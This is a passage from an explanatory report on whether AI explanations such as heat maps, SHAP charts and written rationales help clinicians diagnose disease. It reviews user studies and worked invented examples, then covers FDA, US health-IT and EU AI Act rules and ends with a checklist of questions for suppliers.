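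A heat map can make clinicians doubt a wrong diagnosis without helping them correct it. The network gave one photograph of a child with Kabuki syndrome an 89.5% probability of 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The heat map highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic appearance in Kabuki syndrome, but it did not name a sign or connect it to a syndrome. Geneticists who saw the map were less confident in the wrong diagnosis than those who did not see it, but their accuracy on this photograph fell more.

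Participants rated the probabilities as somewhat useful and both kinds of explanation as unhelpful on average. More than a third gave the heat map the lowest possible rating. Their ratings of the heat map and the chart were nearly identical, and they used the two names interchangeably in their comments, so they probably didn't distinguish between the two explanations. Two participants wrote that they didn't know how to use the explanations, despite a tutorial.

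The study is a preprint with few participants. It used fairly typical examples of syndromes that most geneticists have seen, so it can't show how the tool would affect a doctor facing an unfamiliar disease.

### Primary care physicians and skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with the 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people whose results differed so much. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The detailed figures come from the preprint, and MIT IMES describes the same overall pattern in the published version.

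Each physician saw photographs of 12 cases and typed up to three diagnoses for each. The model was right in about 79% of cases. Physicians received its advice in one of four forms:

- the predicted disease and the model's confidence, with no explanation
- a heat map of the image regions that contributed to the prediction
- similar images with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images and that newer models have long since surpassed

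Some physicians made a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and others saw the advice first. The four forms of advice and two orders divided the physicians into eight groups of only about 19 each.

Without help, the physicians put the correct disease first in 11.5% of cases and anywhere in their list of three in 16.1%. The model's advice raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The larger gain for the full list suggests that many physicians added the model's diagnosis below their own. The model was right in about four fifths of cases, but physicians who saw its advice ranked the correct disease first in only about a third, so they also passed over a lot of good advice.

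Written explanations produced the smallest gain in first-choice accuracy, 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding a written explanation to a prediction makes physicians less accurate, but it also gives no reason to expect explanations of this kind to improve accuracy. GPT-4V wrote reasons for a prediction that a different model had made, so it could not report how that model had reached its answer.

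Physicians' accuracy barely changed when the model was wrong, and Xu and colleagues conclude from this that physicians resisted wrong advice. But their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it had little room to fall. Each physician saw an average of 2.5 cases with wrong advice and, at the starting accuracy, would have answered about 0.3 of them correctly without any advice. Most physicians therefore had no correct answer to change. The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice, because the students did the same task and deferred to the model more often.

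The order of presentation seemed to matter most for written explanations, where showing the advice first raised the share of fully deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. With about 19 physicians per group, that is a difference of three or four people.

The definition of "deferential" is also a problem, because it covers anyone who was right only when the model was right. A physician who rejected the model's wrong diagnosis but gave another wrong one would count as deferential. On a task this difficult, the measure partly reflects a lack of skill, which may help explain why deferential physicians also did worse before they saw any advice.

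Final overall accuracy was about the same for both orders, but the preprint reports that seeing the advice first led to worse results when the model was wrong.

Written explanations had one measurable benefit for physicians. The correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without any AI assistance. Physicians whose confidence better matches their accuracy can better judge when to ask a dermatologist.

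### How lay people responded to the same explanations

The lay participants had the easier task of deciding whether a mole was a melanoma. They were right 69.7% of the time without help, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

| Form of advice | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change in accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
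| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The model would have to be right 61% to 63% of the time to do more good than harm with each form of advice, even though the gains and losses both increase from row to row. The explanations seem to have made people follow the model more often without helping them tell good advice from bad.

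People without medical training also found vague or generic written explanations more convincing, according to MIT IMES. This matters for hospitals that plan to show patients the same explanations they show doctors.

### Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

Developers often present explanations as a safeguard, assuming that a clinician who sees bad reasons will reject the prediction. Jabbour and colleagues published an early test of this assumption in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave clinicians patient descriptions and predictions from deliberately biased models. The explanations did not help the clinicians identify the incorrect predictions.

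An explanation can improve clinicians' average accuracy while making the model's errors harder to catch. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) describe an experiment in which radiologists who saw heat maps were more accurate than those who saw only the model's output, but less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. Whether such a tool helps patients depends on how often it is wrong and how serious those errors are. A patient may lose years to a missed rare disease, and an average across mostly common diagnoses could hide that harm.

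In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Half the participants trusted false diagnoses, which shows that physicians who want explanations can't rely on them to reveal an error. Because that figure pools all the explanation methods, it doesn't show whether a diagnosis without an explanation would have misled fewer participants.

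### Confidence and accuracy

Explanations can make clinicians more confident without clearly improving their diagnoses. In a study that the company Paicon summarised in July 2026, model predictions alone reduced clinicians' errors. Adding explanations reduced errors slightly more, but this further reduction was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations than without. Explanations made clinicians more confident overall but had no significant effect on their trust in the model or reliance on it. Because average performance can improve while some clinicians get worse, a hospital that tests a tool should look at results for individual users.

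Primary care physicians in the skin-disease experiment also became slightly more confident when they saw heat maps or written explanations, but neither improved their accuracy more than the prediction alone did.

Other experiments have found gains in accuracy. In *Dermatologist like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 2.8 percentage points compared with using the same kind of AI without explanations. Eye tracking showed signs of greater mental effort when they disagreed with the AI and when they assessed complex lesions. The extra effort might be worthwhile if they are re-examining the lesion, but it also takes time.

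Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found a benefit from step-by-step reasoning in their radiology experiment, which collected 2,020 assessments. The language model in that experiment explained its own diagnosis, while GPT-4V in the skin-disease study justified another model's prediction. The radiologists were also specialists in the task and could check the reasoning against the images.

These differences suggest, but don't prove, that explanations help most when they name specific signs the clinician knows how to check. A heat map over a child's eyes doesn't show which feature of the eyes matters, so the geneticist has to work that out. Sümer and colleagues propose naming the facial signs, using terms such as those in the Human Phenotype Ontology.

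### What cardiologists liked and misunderstood in SHAP plots

Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that estimates the risk of worsening heart failure from seven blood values. Each participant saw the same patient's risk explained in three ways:

- a SHAP bar chart with one contribution per blood value
- a table of what-if scenarios, in which different blood values would lower the risk
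- a rule stating that two blood values were enough to put the patient in the high-risk band

Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked the SHAP chart first. They liked the bars and colours because they could read them quickly, and ten said the explanation agreed with their clinical view. One cardiologist was reassured that the top factor was NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, because they would have guessed the same.

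Participants misunderstood all three formats, despite a short introduction to each. Seven were unsure about some part of the SHAP chart, such as its units. Six read the what-if scenarios as measurements taken at successive times. Four were unsure about the rule, for example about where its thresholds came from.

Some participants had a more serious misunderstanding without noticing it. Nine said they could learn something about the model's accuracy from the SHAP chart, but the contributions would still add up if the model were badly calibrated. One cardiologist said they would consider the chart when deciding on drug doses. This would be unsafe without other evidence, because a contribution doesn't show what treatment would do.

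The participants were quicker to see this danger in the what-if table. One pointed out that doctors can't directly change NT-proBNP. Another objected to a sodium value that would be "incompatible with life" and warned that a suggested rise in haemoglobin might lead someone to give an inappropriate transfusion. Before a tool goes into use, doctors could review a sample of its scenarios and remove impossible or unsafe changes.

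The rule was the least popular format. Ten participants thought it gave them little clinically useful information, and one complained that it reduced the patient to two laboratory values. Yet it was the only one of the three formats that showed which findings together were enough for the result. The SHAP chart included every blood value, which made it look more complete, but such charts don't show how the values act together.

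The study measured opinions about one patient and one example of each format, so it can't show which format would lead to better decisions. The model was built from only 173 sets of measurements, and Haas and colleagues say it is unsuitable for clinical use.

### What nurses, doctors and patients prefer

Brown and colleagues found a similar preference among 39 nurses and physicians in the United States. Participants reviewed five invented patients at high risk of deterioration, each with an additive explanation, a what-if explanation and a rule. All three types increased their trust in the model and their sense of understanding it, with additive explanations having the strongest effects. Nearly half wanted to see more than one type together.

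All five patients were at high risk, and the model classified them all correctly. Participants therefore had no false alarms to reject, so the experiment can't show whether their extra trust was justified. The explanations also changed which findings participants considered most important. This may help if the model's score reflects a finding that the clinician missed. But an explanation of a score from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model might have drawn a clinician's attention to an antibiotic order they had just written.

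Results from small preference studies can look more certain than they are. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh compared explanations for three maternity cases and chose a hybrid explanation in 30 of 42 responses. The paper reports strong statistical significance (p < 0.001), but each person gave three responses, which are less informative than responses from three different people. The participants also all had less than five years of clinical experience.

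Clinicians may also prefer explanations that confirm what they already believe. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior neonatal doctor favoured one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Others said that a plausible explanation would make them reconsider their view. Both reactions depend on how plausible the explanation seems, and an explanation can seem plausible even if it misrepresents how the model reached its score.

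Patients may want different explanations than physicians do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study that used clinical scenarios, reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with what-if explanations. Additive explanations, the most common format, don't establish causes, so they don't provide what both groups valued. What-if explanations may appeal to patients because they seem to show how to lower the risk, even though they describe only the model.

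The German interviews suggest that doctors disagree about showing such scenarios to patients. One cardiologist thought the scenarios could be educational, while another said that patients want to know whether they will get better or worse and don't need the numbers.

### Whether clinicians can detect a hidden combination

None of these experiments or interviews measured whether clinicians could tell that a model was responding to a combination of findings. Brown and colleagues asked participants to rank individual findings, which left them no way to report a combination. Participants also rated their own understanding, but a clinician could report understanding the triad model better after seeing +2.0 points for each symptom and still believe that the symptoms acted separately.

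Other common measures have the same limitation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions that researchers have asked users, including whether they were satisfied with the output and whether an explanation would help them justify a decision. Users can give high ratings on either question and still misunderstand how the model works.

In a direct test, clinicians would predict the model's behaviour. For example, they could see the invented patient with headache, sweating and palpitations, whose risk score is 6.1%, then learn that the headache is migraine and estimate the new score. The correct answer is 4.1% for the points model and 0.1% for the triad model.

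The two models' SHAP charts are identical, so clinicians who see only the chart can't reliably get both answers right. Another group could see a display that shows joint effects. If that group predicted the scores more accurately, the display would have improved their understanding of the model. The experiment should include both models, because otherwise participants could do well by always assuming that the symptoms act together. It should also include cases the model gets wrong, to test whether better understanding leads to better decisions.

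### Choosing what to display

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes displays that clinical tools already use, including each input's contribution to the prediction, similar cases, and charts of how changing a value would affect the prediction. One tool lets doctors compare normal and abnormal chest X-rays because physicians said they often make decisions this way. A familiar format is a sensible starting point, but the display also has to explain what the score means.

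The table shows how a display could present the invented triad model's output. The first two rows describe the patient with all three symptoms. The last row describes a patient with headache and sweating whose record doesn't mention palpitations.

| Information | Common display | More informative display |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 6.1% | 61 in 1,000 patients with these findings, compared with 1 in 1,000 patients with none of the three symptoms |
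| Explanation | Headache +2.0, sweating +2.0, palpitations +2.0 | Headache, sweating and palpitations together: +6.0. Without any one of them, the score is 0.1% |
| Missing finding | Palpitations: no. Score: 0.1% | Palpitations: not recorded, scored as absent. Score: 0.1%, or 6.1% if present |

**The reference group.** In the German interviews, some clinicians wanted something to compare a score with. One cardiologist said they would learn little from an 83% risk but would call the patient immediately after seeing a tenfold rise. Others asked for normal ranges on the chart. None of the experiments above compared decisions made with and without a reference group. The case for including one comes mainly from the arithmetic of rare diseases, where a score of 6% can be alarming or reassuring depending on the usual risk.

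**Combinations as one item.** Clinicians in both the German and the American study said they preferred separate contributions to rules, which counts against showing a combination as one item. But the German participants objected mainly that the rule left out most of the patient's data. A display could show the combination as one item and keep the other values visible beside it. These studies did not test such a display, and it would also need a limit on the number of combinations shown.

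**Missing data.** The last row of the table is the most useful to a doctor, who can fill in the missing value by asking the patient about palpitations. The experiments above did not test whether marking missing values changes what doctors do. Doctors could ignore too many marks as easily as too many alerts, so a display might mark only the missing values that could move the score across the alert threshold.

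Having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's advice is the only display choice discussed here that the experiments tested directly. Xu and colleagues recommend it because seeing the advice first increased deference. The evidence for physicians is thin, given the size of the groups and the definition of deference. It is also not enough by itself, since the geneticists did this for every photograph and still lost about a fifth of their answers when the network was wrong.

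This order suits a tool that a doctor consults about a patient with puzzling symptoms, but not one such as MendelScan, which searches records for diseases that nobody has considered. In that case, the doctor has no diagnosis to enter before the alert appears. Such a tool could instead show the findings that triggered the alert and ask the doctor what they suggest before it names the disease. This idea would need to be tested, and it could backfire if a busy doctor dismisses the findings without reading further.

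Many clinicians don't want to read an explanation every time. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician who treats people with HIV said they would open the explanation if the score conflicted with their own impression, but probably not if the two agreed. Eight of the 15 German participants wanted explanations in several formats, and one suggested showing the SHAP chart by default with the what-if scenarios a click away.

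Showing explanations only on request saves time, but clinicians may then miss errors that they share with the model. If a model gives a high score mainly because the doctor ordered a test, the score will match the doctor's suspicion, and the doctor will have no reason to open the explanation. The display should therefore warn clinicians automatically when a score depends heavily on a clinician's order or a missing value.

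## Deciding what to require before a tool is used

A hospital can approve a diagnostic tool because its model is readable, because an opaque model comes with explanations, or because an opaque model has performed well on new patients. Explanations of individual scores are the weakest of these reasons on their own. If a model works from a list of coded findings, a hospital can reasonably ask for a readable version first. Models that analyze scans rarely have a readable version, so approving them depends mostly on how well they perform on new patients.

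### The case for readable models

Rudin (2019) made the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. If a simple explanation matched an opaque model for every patient, the hospital could use the explanation in place of the model. A simple explanation of a model the hospital still needs must therefore be wrong for some patients, and the clinician can't tell which ones. This argument applies better to LIME's simplified model than to Shapley values, which can be exact and still mislead.

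Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. Many models usually fit the same dataset about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for some high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well. She also proposes, more mildly, that anyone who introduces an opaque model should report how accurate readable alternatives are. A hospital can ask for this figure whatever it thinks of the wider debate.

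Being able to read a model doesn't necessarily help people use it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked lay people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. Clinicians who know the disease might do better.

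A readable model is also only one of several that fit the data. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that different algorithms for building the same kind of readable model could reach similar accuracy with noticeably different curves. A model's curve for age, for example, correctly shows how that model uses age, but another team might have obtained a different curve from the same records.

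### Whether to give up accuracy

Some developers have accepted lower accuracy for a model they could understand. The researchers on the pneumonia project chose logistic regression over neural networks, even though the networks had a higher AUC. They had good reason not to rely on that AUC. In a test on the same records, a model scores better if it predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and the test can't show the harm that would follow if a hospital acted on that prediction.

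But a less accurate model also harms patients, by missing more cases or raising more false alarms. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked two citizens' juries to weigh accuracy against explanation. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and allocating kidney transplants, but gave explanation at least equal weight in recruitment and criminal justice. However, the scenarios treated each system's accuracy as known, an assumption the pneumonia researchers doubted.

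A hospital may not have to choose between an accurate model and one that clinicians can interpret, because the accuracy lost by using a simpler model is often small. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 282 comparisons from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero, with a confidence interval of about 0.03 in either direction for a model with an AUC of 0.80. Machine learning did better only in the comparisons with a high risk of bias.

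Readable models that are more flexible than logistic regression can do better than it. On Caruana and colleagues' readmission data, their model with pair terms and the best opaque model both had an AUC of about 0.78, against 0.75 for logistic regression. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a free software package for building such models. Its developers at Microsoft found that their readable model did at least as well as two common opaque methods on data about heart disease and breast tumours, but each dataset has only a few hundred patients.

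None of these comparisons focuses on rare diseases, where there may be too few cases to reveal a difference. They also use coded findings and measurements, whereas a readable equation is not a realistic alternative for raw scans, photographs or free text.

If a supplier claims that its opaque model is more accurate, the hospital should ask how many more patients the model finds at the planned alert threshold, for the same number of false alarms. A higher AUC may come from better ranking among patients who would never trigger an alert.

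### Validation in place of explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* that clinicians can't use current explanation methods, such as heat maps, to be sure an individual decision is right. They recommend thorough testing, on the developer's own patients and on patients elsewhere, as a more direct safeguard. They would keep explanations for developers and auditors looking for faults across many cases.

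*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) supports a similar view by comparing AI tools to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, because experience showed that it worked.

The comparison is weaker for rare diseases. Many thousands of people took aspirin, but a rare disease may have too few patients for a calibration test. Validation can also miss a model's faults when the validation data share them. The first Epic Sepsis Model looked accurate until researchers left out the predictions it made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. A hospital that relies on validation should therefore require results from other sites and from predictions made before doctors suspected the disease. If there are too few such cases, tests that edit the findings become more important, although they can't replace the missing outcomes.

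Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, go further and argue that explanations added afterwards can create a false sense of understanding, in which a clinician learns a simplified account and believes they have learned about the model. They advise regulators to focus on evidence of safety and effectiveness rather than require such explanations. The experiments with clinicians partly support this position, because explanations sometimes raised confidence without clearly improving accuracy.

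Babic and colleagues' objection applies fully to an additive explanation of the invented triad model, which hides that the model needs all three symptoms. It applies less to an explanation that states this requirement correctly, since a clinician can use that explanation to predict how the score would change. Their argument doesn't count against readable models, because they distinguish these from explanations added afterwards.

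### Reasons to disagree with a score

Others argue that clinicians need reasons to challenge a model. *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (Grote and Berens, 2020) compares disagreeing with an opaque model to disagreeing with a colleague. A colleague can give reasons, which may reveal that one of them has overlooked something. The clinician can't settle a disagreement with an opaque model this way, and may defer to it to avoid blame. Clinicians also need reasons when a patient asks why an invasive test is necessary.

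A list of contributions does little to help the clinician with either task. If a patient's headache turns out to be migraine, the clinician can learn more by rescoring the patient without the headache, which works even for an opaque model. The clinician can usually justify the test to the patient with the medical evidence and how many people with similar findings have the disease.

*The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) argues that patients who want to contest a diagnosis should be able to find out what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the system and the health professionals. A supplier can provide this information without calculating Shapley values, so contestability is a good reason to require editable inputs and full documentation but a weak reason to require an additive explanation.

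### Readable models that show pairs of findings

A generalised additive model with pair terms calculates a patient's log-odds as

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant. Each fᵢ is a curve for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ is a table or surface for a pair. The explainable boosting machine is one way to build such a model. It usually works as follows:

1. The algorithm improves the curve for one finding at a time with very small decision trees, and cycles through all the findings many times.
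2. It ranks the possible pairs by how much of the remaining error each could remove.
3. It fits tables or surfaces for the highest-ranked pairs and leaves out the rest.

Suppose a model gives 6.1% to anyone with both headache and sweating and 0.1% to everyone else. On the log-odds scale, the difference is 4.17. A pair table can show the whole rule:

| Log-odds added (invented) | No sweating | Sweating |
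|---|---|---|
| No headache | 0 | 0 |
| Headache | 0 | +4.17 |

The software may not display this so clearly, because it usually moves each finding's average effect from the pair table to that finding's own curve. If the four combinations are equally common, each symptom's curve then shows +1.04 when the symptom is present and −1.04 when it is absent. The pair table shows +1.04 for patients with both symptoms or neither, and −1.04 for patients with only one. The scores haven't changed, but a clinician who looked only at the table might think that having neither symptom raises the risk. Anyone reading such a model has to add the values from the curves and the table.

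A model with only pair terms can't reproduce the triad model. If it fitted all eight combinations of symptoms as closely as possible on the log-odds scale, with equal weight for each, it would give these scores:

| Symptoms present (invented) | Triad model | Closest model with pair terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| Any one | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Any two | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| All three | 6.1% | 3.7% |

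The approximation flags the right patient at a threshold of 1%, but it underestimates that patient's risk by about 40%. It also scores a patient with one symptom below a patient with none, which makes no medical sense. On real data, the errors would depend on how many patients have each combination of symptoms.

Developers can fix this by adding a term for the triad or a new input that means "all three symptoms present", but only if they know in advance that the triad matters. For a rare disease, the algorithm may not even select the right pairs, because a combination that occurs in only a few patients reduces the total error very little. A reviewer should therefore ask which combinations the developers added and which ones the algorithm had to find.

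### LIRICAL and the cost of assuming independence

*Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm* (Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues, 2020) describes LIRICAL, a program from the research group behind Exomiser that ranks rare diseases using likelihood ratios. For each finding, the program divides its frequency in patients with a disease by its average frequency across the other diseases in its database. It multiplies these ratios together, along with a ratio for any genetic data, and applies the result to the disease's starting odds. The explanation shows the clinician the calculation itself, with a bar for each ratio.

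The program ranked the correct disease among its first three in 92.9% of 384 published cases, and gave it an average probability of 67.3%. By default, it gives every disease the same starting probability, however common or rare. It also assumes that a patient without one rare disease has another. Its probabilities therefore can't be compared directly with a calibrated risk in a general clinic.

The following example uses the same method with invented frequencies for phaeochromocytoma in patients with high blood pressure, and compares patients who have the tumour with those who don't:

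| Finding (invented frequencies) | With the tumour | Without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Sweating | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| Palpitations | 60% | 12% | 5 |

1. The starting probability is 0.5%, so the odds are 1 to 199.
2. The three ratios multiply to 3 × 4 × 5 = 60.
3. The new odds are 60 to 199, which is a probability of 23%.

This multiplication is valid only if the findings are independent among patients with the tumour and also among patients without it. Suppose that panic attacks often cause both sweating and palpitations, so that 9% of patients without the tumour have both, rather than the 1.8% (15% × 12%) expected if the two were independent. Among patients with the tumour, 36% have both, as independence predicts. The correct ratio for the pair is then 36/9, or 4, the same as for sweating alone, so the palpitations add no evidence once the clinician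 knows about the sweating. The program instead uses 4 × 5, or 20.

With the correct ratio for the pair, the three symptoms multiply the odds by 12 instead of 60, and the probability is 5.7%. The independence assumption made the program's estimate of 23% four times too high. Coding one complaint twice also inflates the estimate. If the record also listed "rapid heartbeat" with a ratio of 5, the estimate would rise from 23% to 60% without any new information.

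Assuming independence can also make the probability too low. Suppose the symptoms are independent in patients without the tumour, but 48% of those with it have all three, rather than the 21.6% that independence predicts. The correct ratio is then about 133, and the probability is 40% instead of 23%. A LIRICAL-style calculation can't give extra weight to a characteristic combination of three symptoms, because it adds each finding's evidence separately on the log-odds scale. The explanation is faithful, and a reviewer can see exactly where the calculation goes wrong, but somebody still has to know which findings occur together.

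### FDA rules on decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the law exempts some decision-support software for clinicians. The agency's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and describes four criteria for the exemption:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as genetic sequences.
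2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss, such as symptoms and individual test results.
3. It supports a clinician's decision with recommendations and does not direct it.
4. The clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that ranks possible diagnoses from symptoms can meet the first three criteria. If it also reads a file of genetic variants, it is a device, as is a program that analyses a heart scan or a photograph of a face. The exemption also doesn't cover urgent decisions, because clinicians have too little time to review the basis for a recommendation. FDA gives sepsis alerts as an example, and its treatment of a 24-hour heart-risk score suggests that ward models such as the one Brown and colleagues studied are also devices.

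A risk score for one disease is harder to classify, because FDA may treat it as a specific diagnostic output, which fails the third criterion. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Its examples include a long-term cardiovascular risk score but no score for a rare disease.

For the fourth criterion, the guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the validation results. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Developers can use another approach if it lets the clinician review the basis for the output.

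In one example in the guidance, developers trained a program on 100,000 cases from ten sites to recommend follow-up after a mammogram. The program fails because the clinician can't see which inputs it used, whether the training and validation data were independent, or what "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

An additive explanation isn't enough by itself because it would address only the last of these three failures, and it's unsettled whether it would fully address even that one. The guidance doesn't name an explanation method, but it says that clinicians benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. For the triad model, an additive explanation lists the right variables but leaves out the logic.

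If a tool fails the fourth criterion, the FDA regulates it as a device but doesn't ban it. The exemption isn't a sign of quality, because an exempt tool may have reached the market without FDA review of its accuracy.

### US disclosure rules for health-record software

Separate US rules cover predictive tools that come with health-record software certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers currently have to provide detailed "source attributes", also known as model cards, for these tools. The government wanted clinical users to have consistent basic information for judging an algorithm's fairness, validity and safety, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final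 rule*.

This requirement applies only until 28 December 2026. ONC's new HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October, then removes all the source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, as The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports.

ONC justified its proposal partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The criticism is fair if clinicians never open the model cards, but a hospital reviewer may still need them. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

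The outgoing requirement concerns how developers designed and tested the tool, so an additive explanation would not satisfy it. The new rule will not require an additive explanation either. After 28 December, hospitals that want the design and testing information will have to ask for it in their contracts. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* adds that developers may still have duties under FDA rules and nondiscrimination laws.

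### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent conformity assessment. Most diagnostic software falls into this group. Three articles of the Act bear on explanations:

- Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
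- Article 14 requires a design that allows human overseers to interpret the output correctly, remain alert to overreliance and override the system.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but not diagnostic devices in general. A patient who receives a risk score from an ordinary diagnostic device would probably have no right to an explanation under this article.

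The duties in Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which the law firm CMS says include medical devices. Until then, existing medical-device law still protects hospitals in the EU.

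The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the article depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and those rules don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. Its practical effect before then is uncertain.

Some tools may avoid the new duties for much longer. A supplier that puts a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could buy a tool in 2029 that never had to meet Article 13 or 14. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030.

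The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. Medical-device law could qualify. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements are affected.

Hospitals must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use these systems, although they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Training clinicians to read a score and its explanation would be an obvious way to do this.

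Articles 13 and 14 don't prescribe a method of explanation, so it is unsettled whether an additive explanation would satisfy them. A supplier could argue that the contributions help clinicians interpret a score. A hospital could reply that clinicians can't interpret it correctly if the explanation doesn't show a combination of inputs that the score depends on. A list of contributions might help describe the main elements of a decision under Article 86, but it doesn't explain the system's role or what the clinician decided.

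### Questions for a supplier

These questions go further than the law requires. Any answer in the second column should stop approval until the supplier corrects the problem or provides the missing evidence.

| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| What does the score predict, in which patients and over what period? | The supplier can't say, or it defined cases by a code that also covers other conditions. |
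| How common was the disease in the training data, and how did you correct the score for patients like ours? | The training data was balanced, and nobody has recalibrated the score. |
| How many people with the disease were in the external test, and what share of alarms would be right here? | The supplier has only an overall accuracy or AUC, or no cases from other sites. |
| Which inputs exist because a clinician already suspects the disease? | The supplier hasn't tested the model on predictions made before those inputs appear. |
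| What happens when a value is missing? | The software treats it as normal and doesn't tell the clinician. |
| How well does the best readable model perform on the same patients? | The tool uses coded findings, but the supplier never tried a readable model. |
| Which comparison patients and which scale does the explanation use? | The supplier doesn't know, or changes them without telling users. |
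| Can we edit a patient's findings and get a new score? | No, not even in a test version. |
| What are the scores for every combination of the disease's defining findings? | The supplier has tested findings only one at a time. |
| If the tool writes its reasons, what happens to the ranking when you remove them from the record? | The supplier has only asked experts whether the text looks sound. |
| How did clinicians perform when the tool was wrong? | The supplier measured only satisfaction or trust, or showed clinicians only correct predictions. |
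| Is the tool a regulated medical device, and if not, why not? | The supplier claims the FDA exemption for a tool that reads scans or variant files, or that supports urgent decisions. |
| Will the contract guarantee full documentation and notice of every model update? | No. |
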